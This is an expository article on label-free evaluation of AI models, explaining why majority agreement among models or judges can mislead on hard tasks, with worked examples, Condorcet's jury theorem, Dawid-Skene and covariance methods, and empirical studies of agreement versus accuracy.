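# Telling whether a task is easy or hard without an answer key, and why label-free evaluation depends on it

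## What is label-free evaluation, and what makes a task easy or hard?

Label-free evaluation estimates how well an AI system answers questions when the correct answers are not available. In ordinary testing, people write questions and work out the correct answers, and a tester counts how often the system's answers match this key. Each correct answer is a label, and the labels for a set of questions are its ground truth. One question is an item, and a set of items of the same kind, such as chest X-rays to sort into healthy and diseased, is a task. Most label-free methods replace the key with other models' answers, repeated answers from the same model, or the verdicts of a model that grades the answers. Any person or model whose answers or verdicts stand in for labels is an evaluator.

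The swap does little harm if the evaluators are mostly right, but if they are mostly wrong, it can reverse the results, and the person running the test may not notice. So before trusting a label-free score, it helps to know whether the task is easy or hard for the evaluators. That is hard to establish without the missing labels.

### Why labels go missing

The most obvious reason to evaluate without labels is money. Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, point out that collecting human answers for every application of language models may cost too much, because the applications are so varied and some need expert annotators. Time is another reason. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonerRank*, mention tasks too new to have any labels, and fields such as cybersecurity and breaking news, where an answer key goes out of date faster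 than annotators can write it.

Sometimes labels exist but the tester can't get them. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) describes this as common in finance, where proprietary data and compliance rules stop firms from sharing correct answers with whoever runs the evaluation.

Other questions strain human ability. In frontier fields, according to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), experts may disagree about the correct answer, and several of them have to deliberate before anyone can defend a label. Some questions are beyond any expert. *Poor-Supervised Evaluation for SuperLLM via Mutual Consistency* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Is the Riemann hypothesis true?", which mathematicians could not answer at the time. A missing label can also be temporary. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 500 unsolved questions from the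 Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, and each question gets its label when somebody solves it.

### The main families of methods

The largest family of methods relies on agreement, meaning how often two evaluators give the same answer to the same item. In the simplest version, the tester treats the most common answer among a group of models as the label and scores each model by how often it matches. Peer-review schemes give more weight to models that seem more capable. Dhurandhar and colleagues take three models at a time, have each one compare the other two, and drop the model that both others rate lower. The idea is that an expert and a merely knowledgeable person can both spot a novice. In Gorbett (2026), *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, a second model reads the first model's answer instead of producing its own, and the method records how improbable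 those words are under the second model.

Self-consistency applies the same idea to a single model by measuring how often it gives the same answer across repeated samples or rewordings of a question, such as a paraphrase, a translation, or the same options in a different order. A model may repeat itself because it has the right answer. Ding (2026) notes in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that it may also do so because every sample uses the same memorised shortcut, or because the model favours whichever option is in a certain position.

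A judge is a language model that grades another model's answers. A judge with a reference answer only has to compare the two, but without one it must work out for itself whether the answer is right. How well it can do this on questions it could not have answered is a separate question. Some methods of this kind grade something other than correctness. *ReasonerRank*, for instance, first checks whether a response follows a prescribed format, then whether the steps of its explanation are coherent and supported by the evidence.

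Logical checks are the most modest family of methods. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the fact that two experts who disagree anywhere on a test cannot both have a perfect score, though complete agreement rules out nothing. One can use counts of the judges' verdicts to work out which scores are arithmetically possible, and raise an alarm if none of them meets a chosen standard. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) compares this to an error-correcting code that catches some errors and misses others.

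Except for logical checks, these methods assume that consistency can serve as a proxy for correctness. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova state this assumption explicitly and sort answers into four groups by whether each is consistent and whether it is correct. Agreement-based methods can catch inconsistent wrong answers, but they cannot distinguish consistent wrong answers from consistent right ones.

### Easy and hard for whom?

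Whether the assumption holds depends on how difficult the task is, and difficulty is relative to who attempts it. Mishra, Arunkumar and colleagues (2022), in *'Hardness' of Samples Need to be Quantified for a Reliable Evaluation System*, observe that a sample that is easy for one model may be difficult for another. In the Rasch model, a basic tool in psychometrics (the science of measuring abilities with tests), the chance of a correct response depends on the gap between the respondent's ability and the item's difficulty. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) extends this model to study judges.

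In label-free evaluation, a task is easy or hard relative to the group of evaluators, and the most important point on the scale is where the majority goes from right to wrong. Suppose five models vote on whether 91 is a prime number. Four answer no and one answers yes. The four are right (91 is 7 times 13), so a tester who uses the majority's answer as the key grades all five models correctly. The models then vote on 119 and split four to one again, but this time the majority answers yes. The tester can't tell from the tally that the majority is now wrong. Since 119 is 7 times 17, the same procedure marks the four wrong models right and the one correct model wrong.

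The difficulty threshold lies between these two cases, at the point where the evaluators' most common answer stops being the right one. The threshold is 50% accuracy when there are two possible answers and the evaluators are equally able and err independently. A task is easy for a group of evaluators if they are above the threshold, and hard if they are below it.

"Easy" and "hard" have slightly different meanings here than in everyday speech. A set of yes/no questions counts as easy if every model in a large group gets 60% of them right, because a majority vote among enough independent models of that quality will usually be correct. Most people would call those questions hard. A sum with forty steps is also easy in this sense, despite the work involved, if the evaluators reliably get it right.

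With more than two options, the threshold depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose four of ten evaluators choose correctly among four options. If the other six split evenly across the three wrong options, the right answer wins with 40% of the vote. If five of the six choose the same wrong option, the right answer loses. A wrong answer that several evaluators give is a shared error, and the more shared errors there are, the more accurate the evaluators must be for their vote to pick the right answer.

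Distinguishing items from tasks also matters, because a panel that does well on a task overall may still have a wrong majority on a tenth of the items. The overall scores will then be roughly right, but the verdicts on those items will be reversed. Someone choosing between two models may not mind this, but it is a problem for someone deciding which individual answers to act on.

### Solving, judging, and what people find difficult

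Evaluators can have several different tasks for the same question, such as solving it or checking a proposed solution. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of step-by-step checking in advanced mathematics, measures both the share of steps each model gets right when it writes a solution and the share it grades correctly when it checks that same solution. Nie and colleagues base their approach to unsolved questions on the hypothesis that checking a candidate answer may be easier than finding one. For example, finding the factors of a large number is much harder than multiplying two proposed factors to check them.

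Verifying an answer is not always easier than generating one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) distinguishes picking the right answer from a list, verifying a given answer, and generating one. It points out that generating is sometimes the easiest of the three, because one correct answer is enough, while a verifier must judge any answer it is given, including near misses. Its example is a request for two networks with different structures. Such a pair is easy to draw, but checking whether two arbitrary large networks have the same structure can take far more effort.

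A group of models can find a task hard to solve but find answers to it easy to judge, or the reverse. Whether a task counts as easy therefore depends on what the evaluation method asks the models to do. It is easy for a method that takes a vote of answers if the voters can solve the items, and for a method that uses a judge if the judge can tell good answers from bad ones.

Difficulty for people is a third quantity. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) measures it by, for example, the school grade at which someone could typically answer a question, and distinguishes such human measures from one based on a model. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) asks a language model how difficult a problem is for a typical language model and, in a separate run, for a typical college graduate. When benchmark builders tag items "easy" or "hard", the tags often reflect something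 else, such as the number of reasoning steps. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats this as nominal difficulty, distinct from the difficulty that shows up in models' scores. People and models can also differ as judges, and Cong and colleagues analyse their ratings of news summaries separately to see whether both struggle with the same ones. Human difficulty matters directly to label-free evaluation when people are the evaluators, but otherwise it is at best a clue to how hard a task is for a model.

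### Hard items and broken ones

Everyone may also fail an item because it is flawed. The question may have two readings, leave out a fact that the answer depends on, or ask about a matter of taste. Such a question has no single right answer for the majority to miss, so the threshold has no meaning.

Nie and colleagues assess difficulty separately from question quality when they select their unsolved questions. To estimate difficulty, they ask how likely a model's attempt is to be correct and how likely experts are to solve the question. They also check whether the question is clear, solvable in principle, and has an objective answer. A question must pass on both difficulty and quality, because a muddled question can also go unanswered for years.

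A tester who confuses hard items with broken ones may throw out sound problems or count faulty ones as hard. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes a method for generating training problems that builds each reference answer from the consensus of several attempts, and so discards any problem on which no attempt supports the reference. This can remove a sound problem that every solver gets wrong. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) lists tasks that look hard because they are impossible to complete as set or because the grading program is faulty. It also lists tasks that look easy because the model has seen them before or has found a shortcut.

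Agreement between evaluators does not distinguish these cases. People may disagree about an ambiguous question just as they do about a difficult one. Models may also agree on an answer when none of the available answers fits. In *NepPlural* (2026), a benchmark of Nepali comments about migration, models had to assign each comment to one of several attitudes. They showed high agreement even on comments that human readers judged to express none of those attitudes.

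### The circularity

Measuring difficulty is routine when labels are available. *LingLanMedBench* (2026), a benchmark for traditional Chinese medicine, scored 14 models on every item and selected a hard subset using the average score and how much the models differed. The direct test of difficulty is an error rate like this, which requires comparing answers with labels. People who need label-free evaluation usually have no labels, so they cannot run the test that would tell them whether it is safe to use.

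*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) considers a researcher who wants to infer ethnicity from names in a new population but has no true labels to check the results against. It suggests running two or three models on a sample and treating their agreement as an early sign of whether the task is feasible. This is sensible but limited, because it uses agreement to decide whether agreement can be trusted, and the vote on 119 would have passed this check.

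Several groups have approached the problem differently. In 2022, Mishra and colleagues proposed that systems give every unlabelled item a hardness score between 0 and 1. They were encouraged that people can often tell a question is difficult without knowing its answer. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues object that existing measures of difficulty depend on ground truth and fail on problems that neither people nor models can yet solve. They instead have a model compare the difficulty of problems two at a time. Nie and colleagues observe that without an answer key, evaluators must validate both the solutions and the difficulty of the questions. Corrada-Emmanuel asks "who judges the judges?", pointing to the regress that arises when judges monitor the models.

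The first two proposals rank items by difficulty. The user of a label-free method also needs to know where the items fall relative to the threshold, since all the items in a perfectly ordered list might lie on the same side of it. This takes some outside knowledge, which could come from anchor items, whose known answers help set the difficulty scale, or from the base rate, the share of items whose correct answer falls in a given class. For example, if one loan in twenty defaults and a panel of models predicts default for half of the loans, we know the panel is wrong about at least 45% of them, even without knowing which ones.

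Yuan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that existing work on models as evaluators had not settled how to make them reliable on questions beyond their own ability. Dhurandhar and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own method, whose ranking could be incorrect if all the models are poor. They add that even a correct ranking may be of limited use in that case. This seems to understate its value, since someone who has to pick one of five weak models would still want to know which of them got 119 right.

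## Why can agreement alone not show whether a task is easy?

The votes on 91 and 119 both split four to one, but the majority was right about 91 and wrong about 119. When there are only two possible answers, adding evaluators or questions doesn't help, because any pattern of agreement that comes from a mostly right panel could also come from a mostly wrong one, even with unlimited data.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

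The mathematical case for trusting a majority goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each member of a group has the same chance of answering a yes/no question correctly, and that chance is above one half. Suppose also that they err independently, so one member's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. Then, for groups with an odd number of members, the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group and approaches 1.

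The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. As the number of votes grows, the share that are correct settles close to p, the probability that each vote is correct. If p is above one half, that share is a majority. For example, if each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three, about 75% in a group of 11, and about 98% in a group of 101.

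The same argument works in reverse. If each member is right 40% of the time, the share of correct votes settles near 40% as the group grows, and the majority in a group of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time. Adding evaluators therefore helps on an easy task and hurts on a hard one, which is why the threshold between the two is 50%.

Real tasks mix easy and hard items. The encyclopedia presents a later theorem, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, that allows for this. It assumes that the members' chance of being right exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. Larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off at the share of easy items plus half the share of coin-toss items, on which members are right half the time. If 80% of the items are easy, 15% are hard and 5% are coin tosses, the accuracy of a very large panel approaches 82.5%, and the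 panel gets nearly all of the hard items wrong.

Independence is also hard to achieve. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other, but they may still have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same faulty concepts. One can try to restore independence by looking only at cases where these shared influences are the same, but in some of those cases the shared evidence will mislead everybody, and p will fall below one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between the theorem's two assumptions, because circumstances that justify one tend to undermine the other.

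### What two evaluators' agreement reveals

Without labels, the tester can't observe p, but can observe how often the evaluators agree. Take two independent evaluators who both have accuracy p on yes/no items. They are both right with probability p². They are both wrong with probability (1 − p)², and since there is only one wrong answer, they then agree as well. So their rate of agreement is

p² + (1 − p)².

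For p = 0.8, this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. For p = 0.2, it is 0.04 + 0.64, which is also 0.68. A tester who sees 68% agreement can't tell whether the evaluators get 80% of items right or 20%.

Evaluators usually differ in ability. Each one's edge over guessing is 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the evaluator is right. The edge is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses, and −1 for someone who is always wrong. Two independent evaluators agree at a rate of one half plus half the product of their edges. If both edges change sign, the product stays the same, and so does the agreement rate.

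Agreement between two independent evaluators still gives some information about difficulty. If they agree on about half the items, at least one of them is close to guessing, so the task is not easy for both. If they agree on 95%, either both are right on nearly all the items or both are wrong on nearly all of them, and agreement alone can't show which.

### Three evaluators

With two evaluators, the tester has one agreement rate and two unknown accuracies. With three, the tester has three rates and three unknowns, which is enough to narrow the accuracies to two possible solutions. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell derive the general formula in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*.

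Suppose models A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives the products of their edges, which are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the third gives the square of A's edge, 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so the edge is either 0.8 or −0.8. The same steps give 0.6 or −0.6 for B, and 0.4 or −0.4 for C. Because all three products are positive, the edges must share a sign.

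| Model | Accuracy if the task is easy | Accuracy if the task is hard |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% |
| B | 80% | 20% |
| C | 70% | 30% |

The two solutions rank the three models in opposite orders, so even someone who only wants to pick the best model needs to know which column applies.

Platanios and colleagues point out that replacing every error rate with one minus that rate leaves all the agreement rates unchanged. They therefore require every error rate to be below 50%, which they call "a very reasonable constraint", and note that their methods work only if this is true. They tested four classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) on whether phrases such as "Monongahela" belonged to categories such as rivers. Across 15 categories, a version of the method that tolerates some dependence between errors estimated the individual error rates to within about half a percentage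 point on average. But they already knew from the way they set up the problem that the true error rates were below 50%. The experiment shows that agreement can be used to estimate accuracy precisely once somebody has established that the task is easy.

### The Dawid–Skene model

So far each evaluator has had a single accuracy, but many are better at recognising one answer than the other. A cautious radiologist may catch nearly every tumour but also raise many false alarms. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a model that gives each evaluator a sensitivity, the share of true "yes" items it answers correctly, and a specificity, the share of true "no" items it answers correctly. The model assumes that, among items with the same true answer, evaluators err independently and all items are equally difficult.

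Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, describe the usual way to fit the model. The procedure starts from a guess at the labels, commonly the majority vote. It estimates each evaluator's sensitivity and specificity as if the guess were correct, weights the votes by these estimates to make a better guess, and repeats. Each round improves the fit, but the procedure can get stuck at a solution that isn't the best. Starting from the majority vote also favours the solution in which the majority is mostly right, even though the reversed solution, in which the majority is mostly wrong, fits the answers equally well.

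Parisi and colleagues found a more direct method, which makes the ambiguity easy to see. Code each "yes" as +1 and each "no" as −1, and compute the covariance of every pair of classifiers, a measure of how far their answers rise and fall together. Let πᵢ be classifier i's balanced accuracy, the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Let b be the share of items whose true answer is "yes" minus the share whose true answer is "no". Then for any two different classifiers i and j,

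covariance of i and j = (1 − b²)(2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1).

When the true answer changes from "no" to "yes", classifier i's average answer moves by 2(2πᵢ − 1) and classifier j's by 2(2πⱼ − 1). Their errors are otherwise independent, so their answers vary together only because both depend on the true answer. The covariance is therefore the product of the two movements, multiplied by the share of "yes" items and the share of "no" items. The product of those shares is (1 − b²)/4, so the covariance is (1 − b²)(2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1).

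Arrange the covariances in a square table with one row and one column per classifier, and ignore the diagonal, where each classifier meets itself. Every remaining entry is the product of a number belonging to its row and a number belonging to its column. Mathematicians call such a table a rank-one matrix. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, write the number for classifier i as

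vᵢ = √(1 − b²) × (2πᵢ − 1).

If at least three classifiers do better or worse than chance, the table determines the size of each vᵢ but not its sign, because (−vᵢ)(−vⱼ) = vᵢvⱼ. Reversing all the signs turns every balanced accuracy π into 1 − π, so 0.8 becomes 0.2. This ambiguity remains even with the exact covariances that an infinite test would give.

One might try to get further by looking at three classifiers at a time, since a product of three edges does change sign when all of them flip. Jaffe and colleagues derive the corresponding formula for triples:

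−2b(1 − b²)(2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1)(2πₖ − 1).

The factor b at the front of the expression causes the problem. If the more common true answer switches between "yes" and "no", b also changes sign, and the two changes cancel. If the two answers are equally common, b is zero, so the whole expression is zero.

No other statistic of the answers can do better than agreement. Suppose a panel is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no test where 70% of the true answers are "yes". If every true answer were reversed and the panel's answers stayed the same, the panel would be right 20% of the time, on a test where 30% of the true answers are "yes". Every tally the tester could compute would be the same in both cases, because the panel's answers haven't changed. To tell the two cases apart, the tester needs information about the true answers or the panel that isn't in the panel's responses.

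### Assuming that most evaluators beat chance

To supply the missing knowledge, Jaffe and colleagues assume that more than half of the classifiers have a balanced accuracy above 50%, and they say that some assumption of this kind is needed. Parisi and colleagues make a similar assumption and remark that it "easily" resolves the ambiguity.

If the evaluators are about equally able, assuming that most of them beat chance is almost the same as assuming that the task is easy for them. The two assumptions can differ when the evaluators' abilities are uneven. With three classifiers at 51% and two at 10%, most of them beat chance, yet the majority vote is usually wrong. The covariance method can do better than a simple vote here, because it can detect that the two bad classifiers oppose the other three and count their votes in reverse. But it still relies on the tester being right that the three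 are the good ones.

The assumption is often sensible. A classifier trained on thousands of labelled examples will normally beat chance on new examples of the same kind. Parisi and colleagues note that it may not if the training data are too few or unlike the test data. They simulated 100 classifiers with balanced accuracies spread evenly between 30% and 80%, so about 40 were worse than chance. Using 600 unlabelled items, their method gave the greatest weight to the most accurate classifier in at least 80% of runs. This is a good result with so many bad classifiers, but they were still a minority. If the accuracies had ranged from 20% to 70%, most of the classifiers would have been worse than chance, and the same assumption would have led to the wrong sign and reversed the ranking.

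The reasoning so far also assumes that classifiers make independent errors. Parisi and colleagues study what happens when some classifiers form a "cartel" that predicts a shared target other than the truth. If that target is unrelated to the truth and the other classifiers produce the stronger pattern, the cartel has little effect on their method. In simulations, the method remained nearly perfect when the cartel made up 20% of the classifiers. When the cartel grew too large, every method they tried failed.

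Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, replace the cartel with hidden sources, each of which several classifiers follow imperfectly. In the extreme case where all the classifiers follow one source, their answers look just as they would if that source were the truth, so the covariance method measures how faithfully each classifier copies the source. If five students learn from a textbook with a mistaken chapter, the one who studied hardest will agree most with the others on questions from that chapter and score lowest. Language models learn from overlapping text, so they may well resemble these students.

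### What a base rate adds

Reversing every true answer also swaps the base rates of the two classes. A tester who knows the base rates can therefore rule out one of the two solutions, unless the classes are equally common.

Suppose 70% of the true answers are "yes". An evaluator with 80% accuracy on both kinds of item says "yes" to 80% of the true "yes" items and 20% of the true "no" items, which is 0.56 + 0.06, or 62% of the test. An evaluator with 20% accuracy says "yes" to 0.14 + 0.24, or 38%. Two evaluators with 80% accuracy agree with each other as often as two with 20% accuracy do, but we can distinguish the pairs by how often they say "yes". If only half of the true answers are "yes", both kinds of evaluator say "yes" half the time.

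Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian (2010), in *Unsupervised Supervised Learning I*, turn this into a formula. If r is the true share of "yes" items and s is the evaluator's share of "yes" answers, then

accuracy = (r + s − 1) / (2r − 1).

This method needs only one evaluator, so it doesn't use agreement. They suggest applying it where good statistics already exist, such as how common a disease is or how often each letter appears in English text.

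Knowing only which true answer is more common can be enough. In *Unsupervised Supervised Learning II*, Balasubramanian, Donmez and Lebanon (2010) consider a classifier that gives each item a numerical score, and assume the scores form two overlapping bell curves, one for each true answer. The unlabelled scores reveal the shapes and sizes of the curves, but not which curve belongs to which answer. Someone who knows that healthy patients outnumber sick ones can match the larger curve to the healthy patients, without knowing the exact proportion. The same fact would determine the sign of b in the formula for triples, and so the sign of the accuracies.

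The formula of Donmez and colleagues has two weaknesses. First, its accuracy estimate becomes more sensitive to measurement error as the classes approach equal size. When 70% of the true answers are "yes", an error of one percentage point in the measured share of "yes" answers shifts the estimated accuracy by 2.5 points. When 52% are "yes", the same error shifts it by 25 points.

The second is that it assumes the evaluator is equally good at both kinds of item. An evaluator that ignores the questions and says "yes" at random 62% of the time would get an estimated accuracy of 80%, although its real accuracy is about 55%. Two such evaluators, working independently, agree on about 53% of items, while two that are 80% accurate agree on 68%. Checking the agreement rate can therefore reveal a problem that the base rate alone would not show.

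Another remedy, from Donmez and colleagues, is to test the evaluator on two populations with different base rates, such as patients from two hospitals. Suppose 70% of patients have the disease at the first hospital and 30% at the second. An evaluator with 80% accuracy will output "yes" for 62% of patients at the first and 38% at the second. The random evaluator will output "yes" for 62% at both. This works as long as the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places.

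Base rates are less useful for the multiple-choice questions that testers often give language models. Shuffling the options makes every position equally likely to hold the right answer. This stops models from gaining by favouring one position, but it also makes the base rate uninformative, so the tester needs other outside knowledge, such as labels for a few of the items.

### More than two options

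With more than two options, evaluators can be wrong without agreeing, which reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it. Suppose evaluators choose independently among four options, and on every item 40% of them choose one option and 20% choose each of the others. Two evaluators agree with probability 0.4² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.28. If the most popular option is right, the evaluators are 40% accurate and their vote gives the correct answer. If one of the other options is right, they are 20% accurate and their vote is wrong. The answer shares and the agreement rate are the same in both cases.

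The ambiguity is much smaller if the evaluators' mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, as Donmez and colleagues assume in the simplest version of their model. Two evaluators with the same accuracy p then agree at a rate of p² + (1 − p)²/(k − 1), where k is the number of options. With four options, evaluators who are always wrong agree only a third of the time, and any higher rate means that they are right more than half the time. With ten options, evaluators who are always wrong agree on only 11% of items. This is why it's much more reassuring when two people working separately arrive at the same six-digit number than when they both say "yes".

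The reassurance depends on mistakes being scattered, but good question writers try to include tempting wrong options. Open-ended questions don't guarantee scattered mistakes either. Instead of asking whether 119 is prime, we could ask for its smallest factor greater than 1. This allows many wrong answers, but the four models that classify 119 as prime would all answer 119, so the correct answer, 7, would still lose four to one.

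Having more options also makes it harder to work out which wrong options a classifier chooses. Jaffe and colleagues (2014) study what a tester can learn by grouping the options into two sets in every possible way and computing averages and pairwise covariances. They prove that this is generally not enough to recover how often each classifier mistakes any given option for any other, even if the base rates are known. Under further assumptions, a tester can recover more by analyzing three classifiers at a time.

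### A test with doctors and forecasters

Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, tested whether people who agree more with others are also more accurate. They started from the same mathematics. In a group of N people who make independent yes/no decisions, compare persons i and j by their average agreement with everyone else. The expected difference is

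(pⱼ − pᵢ) × (N − 2)/(N − 1) × (2p̄ − 1),

where p̄ is the average accuracy of the rest of the group. If p̄ is above one half, the more accurate person agrees more with the others. For instance, take two members of a group of ten who are right 80% and 60% of the time, while the other eight average 70%. The better one's average agreement is about 7 percentage points higher.

They then examined four existing datasets with known correct answers, covering medical diagnosis, political forecasting and general knowledge. In each one, they correlated people's average agreement with their accuracy, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when both measures put people in the same order.

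| Dataset | People | Cases | Correlation between agreement and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer from mammograms | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Skin cancer from images of lesions | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
| Political events | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| Which of two US cities is larger | 99 students | 1,000 | 0.84 |

These are strong correlations for a method that uses no answer key. When Kurvers and colleagues selected people by how much they agreed with others on one set of cases, those people did better than average on a separate set. Between 20 and 30 decisions per person were enough to identify the better performers reliably. Groups of three who agreed more with each other also made better majority decisions. The results held even though people's decisions were moderately correlated, which the simple formula does not allow for.

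However, the average person was well above chance in all four datasets, so none of them shows what happens on a hard task. When p̄ falls below one half, the last factor in the formula becomes negative, so the more accurate person should agree less with the others. In the example above, if the other eight averaged 30% instead of 70%, the better person's agreement would be about 7 points lower. The researchers also simulated groups drawn from many distributions of ability, and the correlation turned negative where average accuracy was below one half. A tester who used agreement to choose experts for such a task would tend to choose the least accurate people.

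They also found that the best performers resembled each other, whereas the worst performers did not resemble other poor performers. The formula predicts this pattern when the weakest people are close to guessing, because someone with an edge near zero agrees with everyone about half the time. People who were reliably wrong would still agree with each other, so the finding does not make agreement a safer guide than the formula suggests.

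Kurvers and colleagues separated "kind" cases, which most people got right, from "wicked" ones, which most got wrong. People who agreed more with others tended to be more accurate on the kind cases but not on the wicked ones. So even on tasks that are easy overall, choosing the people who agreed most did not find those who could solve the hardest cases.

Kurvers and colleagues stress that their method requires no record of anyone's past performance, only knowledge of whether the group's members are right more often than wrong on average. They consider better-than-even average accuracy a reasonable expectation for many, if not most, yes/no decisions. Past patients' outcomes can confirm it for radiologists reading mammograms, but there may be no such record for a panel of models facing questions that nobody has answered.

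## Does agreement between models still track accuracy as tasks get harder?

The mathematics shows that agreement can mislead a tester, but not how often this happens with real models. Researchers can measure this by running label-free methods on questions that have an answer key and consulting the key only at the end. In such tests, agreement usually ranks models well if they differ widely in ability. It is a poorer guide to whether a particular answer is right, because models often repeat their own mistakes and each other's. Agreement seems to become less reliable as accuracy falls, but the evidence is thin because most comparisons between easier and harder tasks also change the kind of answer required.

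### Ranking models by agreement

In 2024, Yuan and colleagues introduced PoEM, a method that ranks models by how often they agree with one another. It builds on a theorem in which a reference model's answers replace the answer key. Of any two models, the one that agrees more with the reference is more accurate if there are infinitely many questions, the reference does better than random guessing, and its answers are independent of the other models' answers.

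To see why this works, suppose each question has k options and mistakes fall evenly on the wrong ones. If the reference has accuracy r and the two models have accuracies p and q, their rates of agreement with the reference differ by

(p − q)(kr − 1)/(k − 1).

With four options and a reference that is right 40% of the time, a model with 60% accuracy agrees with it on 32% of questions and a model with 30% accuracy on 26%. If the reference is right only 10% of the time, the figures become 18% and 24%, so the worse model looks better. The ranking reverses when the reference's accuracy falls below that of random guessing, which is 1/k for questions with k options. This threshold is 50% for yes/no questions. For open-ended maths problems it is close to zero, so almost any reference with some ability ranks the models correctly. Yuan and colleagues assume that their models beat chance, which settles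 whether higher agreement indicates higher or lower accuracy.

The lack of independence between models caused more trouble. Yuan and colleagues tried each of 16 language models as the reference on precalculus problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The rankings varied greatly with the choice of reference, and a bad choice could produce a ranking that correlated negatively with the models' true accuracy. Models from the same series, such as Llama 2, tended to give the same answers, so they overrated each other. Across all seven subjects in MATH, a randomly chosen reference gave an average correlation of only 0.28.

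PoEM therefore uses many references. It starts by scoring each model by its average agreement with all the models. It then uses the scores as weights, so agreeing with a strong model counts for more, and recalculates until the weights settle. Next it drops the lowest-weighted model from the references and recalculates, though the dropped model still receives a score. It repeats this step until dropping another model would lower the average score.

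With this method, the average correlation with true accuracy was 0.97 on MATH, 0.97 on a dialogue-rating task, and 0.99 on reading comprehension, or 0.98 overall. Averaging each model's agreement with the others, without weights or dropping, gave 0.87 on MATH. However, the 16 models ranged from small ones with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4 Turbo, so many of the gaps between them were large, and choosing between five similar models is harder.

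The results also varied by subject. PoEM's correlation was above 0.99 for algebra and prealgebra, but 0.96 for precalculus and 0.91 for intermediate algebra. The simple average's correlation fell further, from about 0.95 in the first two subjects to 0.79 in precalculus and 0.74 in intermediate algebra. A shortage of questions can't explain this, because intermediate algebra had more questions than prealgebra. Yuan and colleagues found that the rankings were better in subjects where the models were more accurate, and they advise testers to avoid questions that are clearly too hard for the models. This is reasonable advice for comparing models in general, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know how models perform on those hard questions.

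Dhurandhar and colleagues found a similar pattern with their triplet method, in which two of three models vote out the weakest. They prove that the vote is correct under a certain condition. Let the three accuracies be a, b and c, from best to worst, and suppose that no two models give the same wrong answer on more than a share m of the questions. The method correctly identifies the weakest model if

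c < a + b − 1 − m.

Suppose three models have accuracies a, b and c, from best to worst, and the weakest gives the same wrong answer as either of the others on at most a share m of the questions. The two better models must both be right on at least a + b − 1 of the questions, while the weakest can agree with either of them on at most c + m. If a + b − 1 is greater than c + m, the two better models must agree with each other more often than either agrees with the weakest. Accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60% satisfy this condition if m is 5%, because 70% is greater than 65%. If the two better models score 50% and 45%, no third model can satisfy it, because c would have to be negative.

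The method can still work without this guarantee. In simulated multiple-choice tests, Dhurandhar and colleagues compared its rankings with the true ones on a measure where 1 is a perfect match. The more thorough version of the method scored 0.98 when the best model had 90% accuracy, 0.93 at 70%, 0.83 at 50% and 0.69 at 30%. Treating the most common answer as the key gave nearly the same results. Part of the decline probably comes from the models being closer in accuracy. If the best model scores 30%, all the others must fit between zero and 30%, and the researchers found that models of similar quality are harder to rank. Every method did very poorly when the questions had few options, because weak models then often gave the same wrong answers and rated each other highly.

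### Votes on simple classification tasks

de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026), in *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, tested majority voting on the kind of work that social scientists often need done in bulk. Eleven models from six companies sorted 1,000 texts from each of four datasets into categories. For the dataset on why scientists cite a paper, the researchers tried one prompt that defined the categories and another that only named them.

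They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when everyone always agrees. They also published how often each model matched the majority and the human labels. The last column below, calculated from these figures, shows whether the models that agreed more with the majority were also more accurate.

| Task | Categories | Alpha | Accuracy of vote | Best single model | Rank correlation between agreement and accuracy |
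|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of Wikipedia entry | 14 | 0.93 | 98.5% | 98.7% | 0.97 |
| Film review, positive or negative | 2 | 0.91 | 95.2% | 96.1% | 0.85 |
| Topic of news story | 4 | 0.90 | 87.4% | 91.3% | −0.01 |
| Purpose of citation, with definitions | 3 | 0.68 | 78.4% | 81.6% | 0.77 |
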